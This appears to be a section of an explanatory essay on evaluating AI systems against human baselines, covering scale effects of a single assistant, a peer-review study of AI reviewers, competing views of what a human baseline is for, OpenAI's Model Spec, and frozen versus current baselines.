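### One assistant, many users

An AI can also affect far more people than the person it is compared with. A careers adviser who always deletes explanations of career gaps from cover letters affects only the people she advises, but an assistant with the same habit could affect thousands of applicants, and employers might start to find an explained gap odd. Comparing letters one at a time wouldn't reveal this problem, because each could look reasonable next to an adviser's version.

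The peer-review study by Kim and colleagues measured this kind of sameness by pairing criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper. Both criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, compared with 3% of pairs from two people. Part of the gap comes from the length of the reviews. If two people each make nine criticisms and agree on all of them, only nine of the 81 pairs match, or 11%, while two AI reviewers with four criticisms each could match on four of 16, or 25%. But the AI reviewers came much closer to their maximum than the people did to theirs.

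Evaluators can use a human baseline to detect this problem if they compare whole groups of responses, as in the study of essay edits, where the models changed the essays in a shared direction. The human group should represent all the editors the AI might replace.

The AI may also lack knowledge that justifies a person in acting boldly. An editor who has worked with a writer for years might cut a page without asking. An AI that doesn't know the writer and asks before cutting departs from what the editor did, but isn't at fault. The evaluator should consider how boldly a competent person would have acted with only the AI's information.

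Missing context can also make an AI too bold. The scientists' most common complaint about the AI reviewers, made in 54 of 260 comments on their weaknesses, was that the reviewers didn't know the field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for omitting details outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. An expert replied that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keeps those details internally and doesn't expect authors to release them. The criticism was accurate but, in the expert's view, irrelevant to this paper.

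### Norm, minimum, warning signal or partner

People who use human baselines disagree about what the human response is for. Some treat it as the *norm*, meaning that the AI should do what the person would have done. Abdulhai and colleagues take this position on writing assistance, and it makes most sense when the work expresses someone's own views. Ying and colleagues also argue, on practical grounds, that people can more easily predict and work with an AI that behaves as people do. But applied as a general rule, this position would require the AI reviewers to discard their valid new criticisms.

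Treating the human response as a *minimum* lets the AI improve on it. An employer might accept an AI reviewer that does at least as well as the weakest human reviewer it would hire. All three models in the peer-review study passed that test on average. But a model that does well on average can still make rare, serious errors, so a minimum for medical notes should include a separate limit on dangerous mistakes.

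The four-step procedure treats a departure as a *warning signal*. This requires the least trust in the human response, because a departure only prompts an investigation. It also takes the most work, because the number of departures doesn't measure quality and someone has to judge them. It is a sensible default when an evaluator has good human records but no strong reason to think the people in them were right.

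Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators should treat the human as a partner and assess what people and AI achieve together. They worry that testing AI alone against people alone encourages developers to build replacements for workers. Such tests also neglect useful abilities, such as asking good questions, admitting uncertainty and helping the user learn.

Bansal and colleagues found that a more accurate AI can make a human-AI team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when the AI will be wrong. In another study, non-experts produced work closer to expert quality when a language model commented on their drafts. Experts did worse when the model wrote the main text, because its version anchored their thinking.

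Kulveit and colleagues propose using tests of AI alone for quick screening, simulated partners during development, and tests with real people mainly for systems close to release. They acknowledge that simulated partners probably underrepresent people's fatigue, biases and diversity. Their proposal addresses a different question from a comparison of A(x) with H(x), but evaluators still need a human baseline, because measuring how much more a person achieves with AI requires knowing what that person would have achieved without it.

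### What OpenAI asks of its models

Another possible standard is what a conscientious professional would do. This differs from what most professionals do on a busy day, so a record of ordinary work is only indirect evidence of that standard. An evaluator could instead ask experienced practitioners which actions they would defend, or consult the profession's written rules.

OpenAI's guidelines include parts of this standard. When it announced an earlier version, OpenAI compared its models to "a high-integrity human assistant" who helps people make their own decisions without steering them towards an agenda. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

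Professional norms are only part of the standard in OpenAI's updated Model Spec, which is organised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these is care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms and doing work people can rely on. The others are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, and supporting people's ability to choose for themselves.

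OpenAI also adjusts the standard to an AI's position. In the 2025 version, OpenAI ranks its own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. If two of the most basic rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. A human professional often can't do that. For example, a nurse who does nothing for a patient may cause harm. OpenAI also tells models to ask clarifying questions when appropriate and to limit side effects, and notes the risks of a system that deals with hundreds of millions of people. The 2026 update adds guidance on using past conversations and stored memories to understand what someone wants, which could supply some of the context a human colleague would have.

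Under these guidelines, the AI could reasonably suggest cutting the nurse's explanation if it told her what it had removed and why, so that she could decide for herself. An evaluator who compared only the finished letters would not see whether the AI had told her about the cut.

### Baselines when most people use AI

Once competent people routinely work with AI, "what a person would have done" has two meanings. A *frozen baseline* is a set of responses people gave without AI, which the evaluator reuses unchanged. A *current baseline* is what people do now with their usual tools, including AI.

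A current baseline and a frozen one can give very different results. In the cover letter example, advisers without AI deleted the explanation 30% of the time, and the AI deleted it 60% of the time. Suppose advisers start working from AI drafts and their rate rises to 50%. Measured against a current baseline, the departure falls from 30 percentage points to 10, although the AI hasn't changed. Only the frozen baseline shows how far both the advisers and the AI have moved from earlier practice.

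A frozen baseline is therefore better for tracking how AI behaviour or human habits change over the years, but it gradually stops describing what people would do without the AI being evaluated. If an employer would otherwise hire an adviser who uses AI, the relevant comparison is with that adviser. Recruiters' expectations may also have changed since the evaluator collected the frozen responses. Including some of those responses in each new round of blinded rating would show whether the judges' standards have changed.

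A current baseline can quickly become outdated because it depends on which AI people use. In METR's pilot, for example, a baseline from people using Claude Opus 4.6 would be much easier to beat than one from people using Claude Fable 5. The report should therefore give the date, the model, and how much people used it.

Results can be hard to compare when some human baselines allow AI and others don't. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates how long tasks would take a typical AI researcher without AI, while METR let people use language models on some of its tasks. If a task takes ten hours without AI and five with it, a model that completes it gets credit for ten hours of human work under the first baseline and five under the second.

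Comparing an AI with people who use that same AI would understate how far it departs from human work, as comparisons with edited drafts of medical notes do. A better current baseline would include people who use various models, with a record of which model each person used.

It is best to report both baselines if the budget allows. If an evaluator can afford only one, a frozen baseline is better for studying how AI changes people's work, and a current one is better for deciding whether to adopt a tool. For new kinds of work, collecting the AI-free responses is more urgent, because many developers already decline to work without AI.
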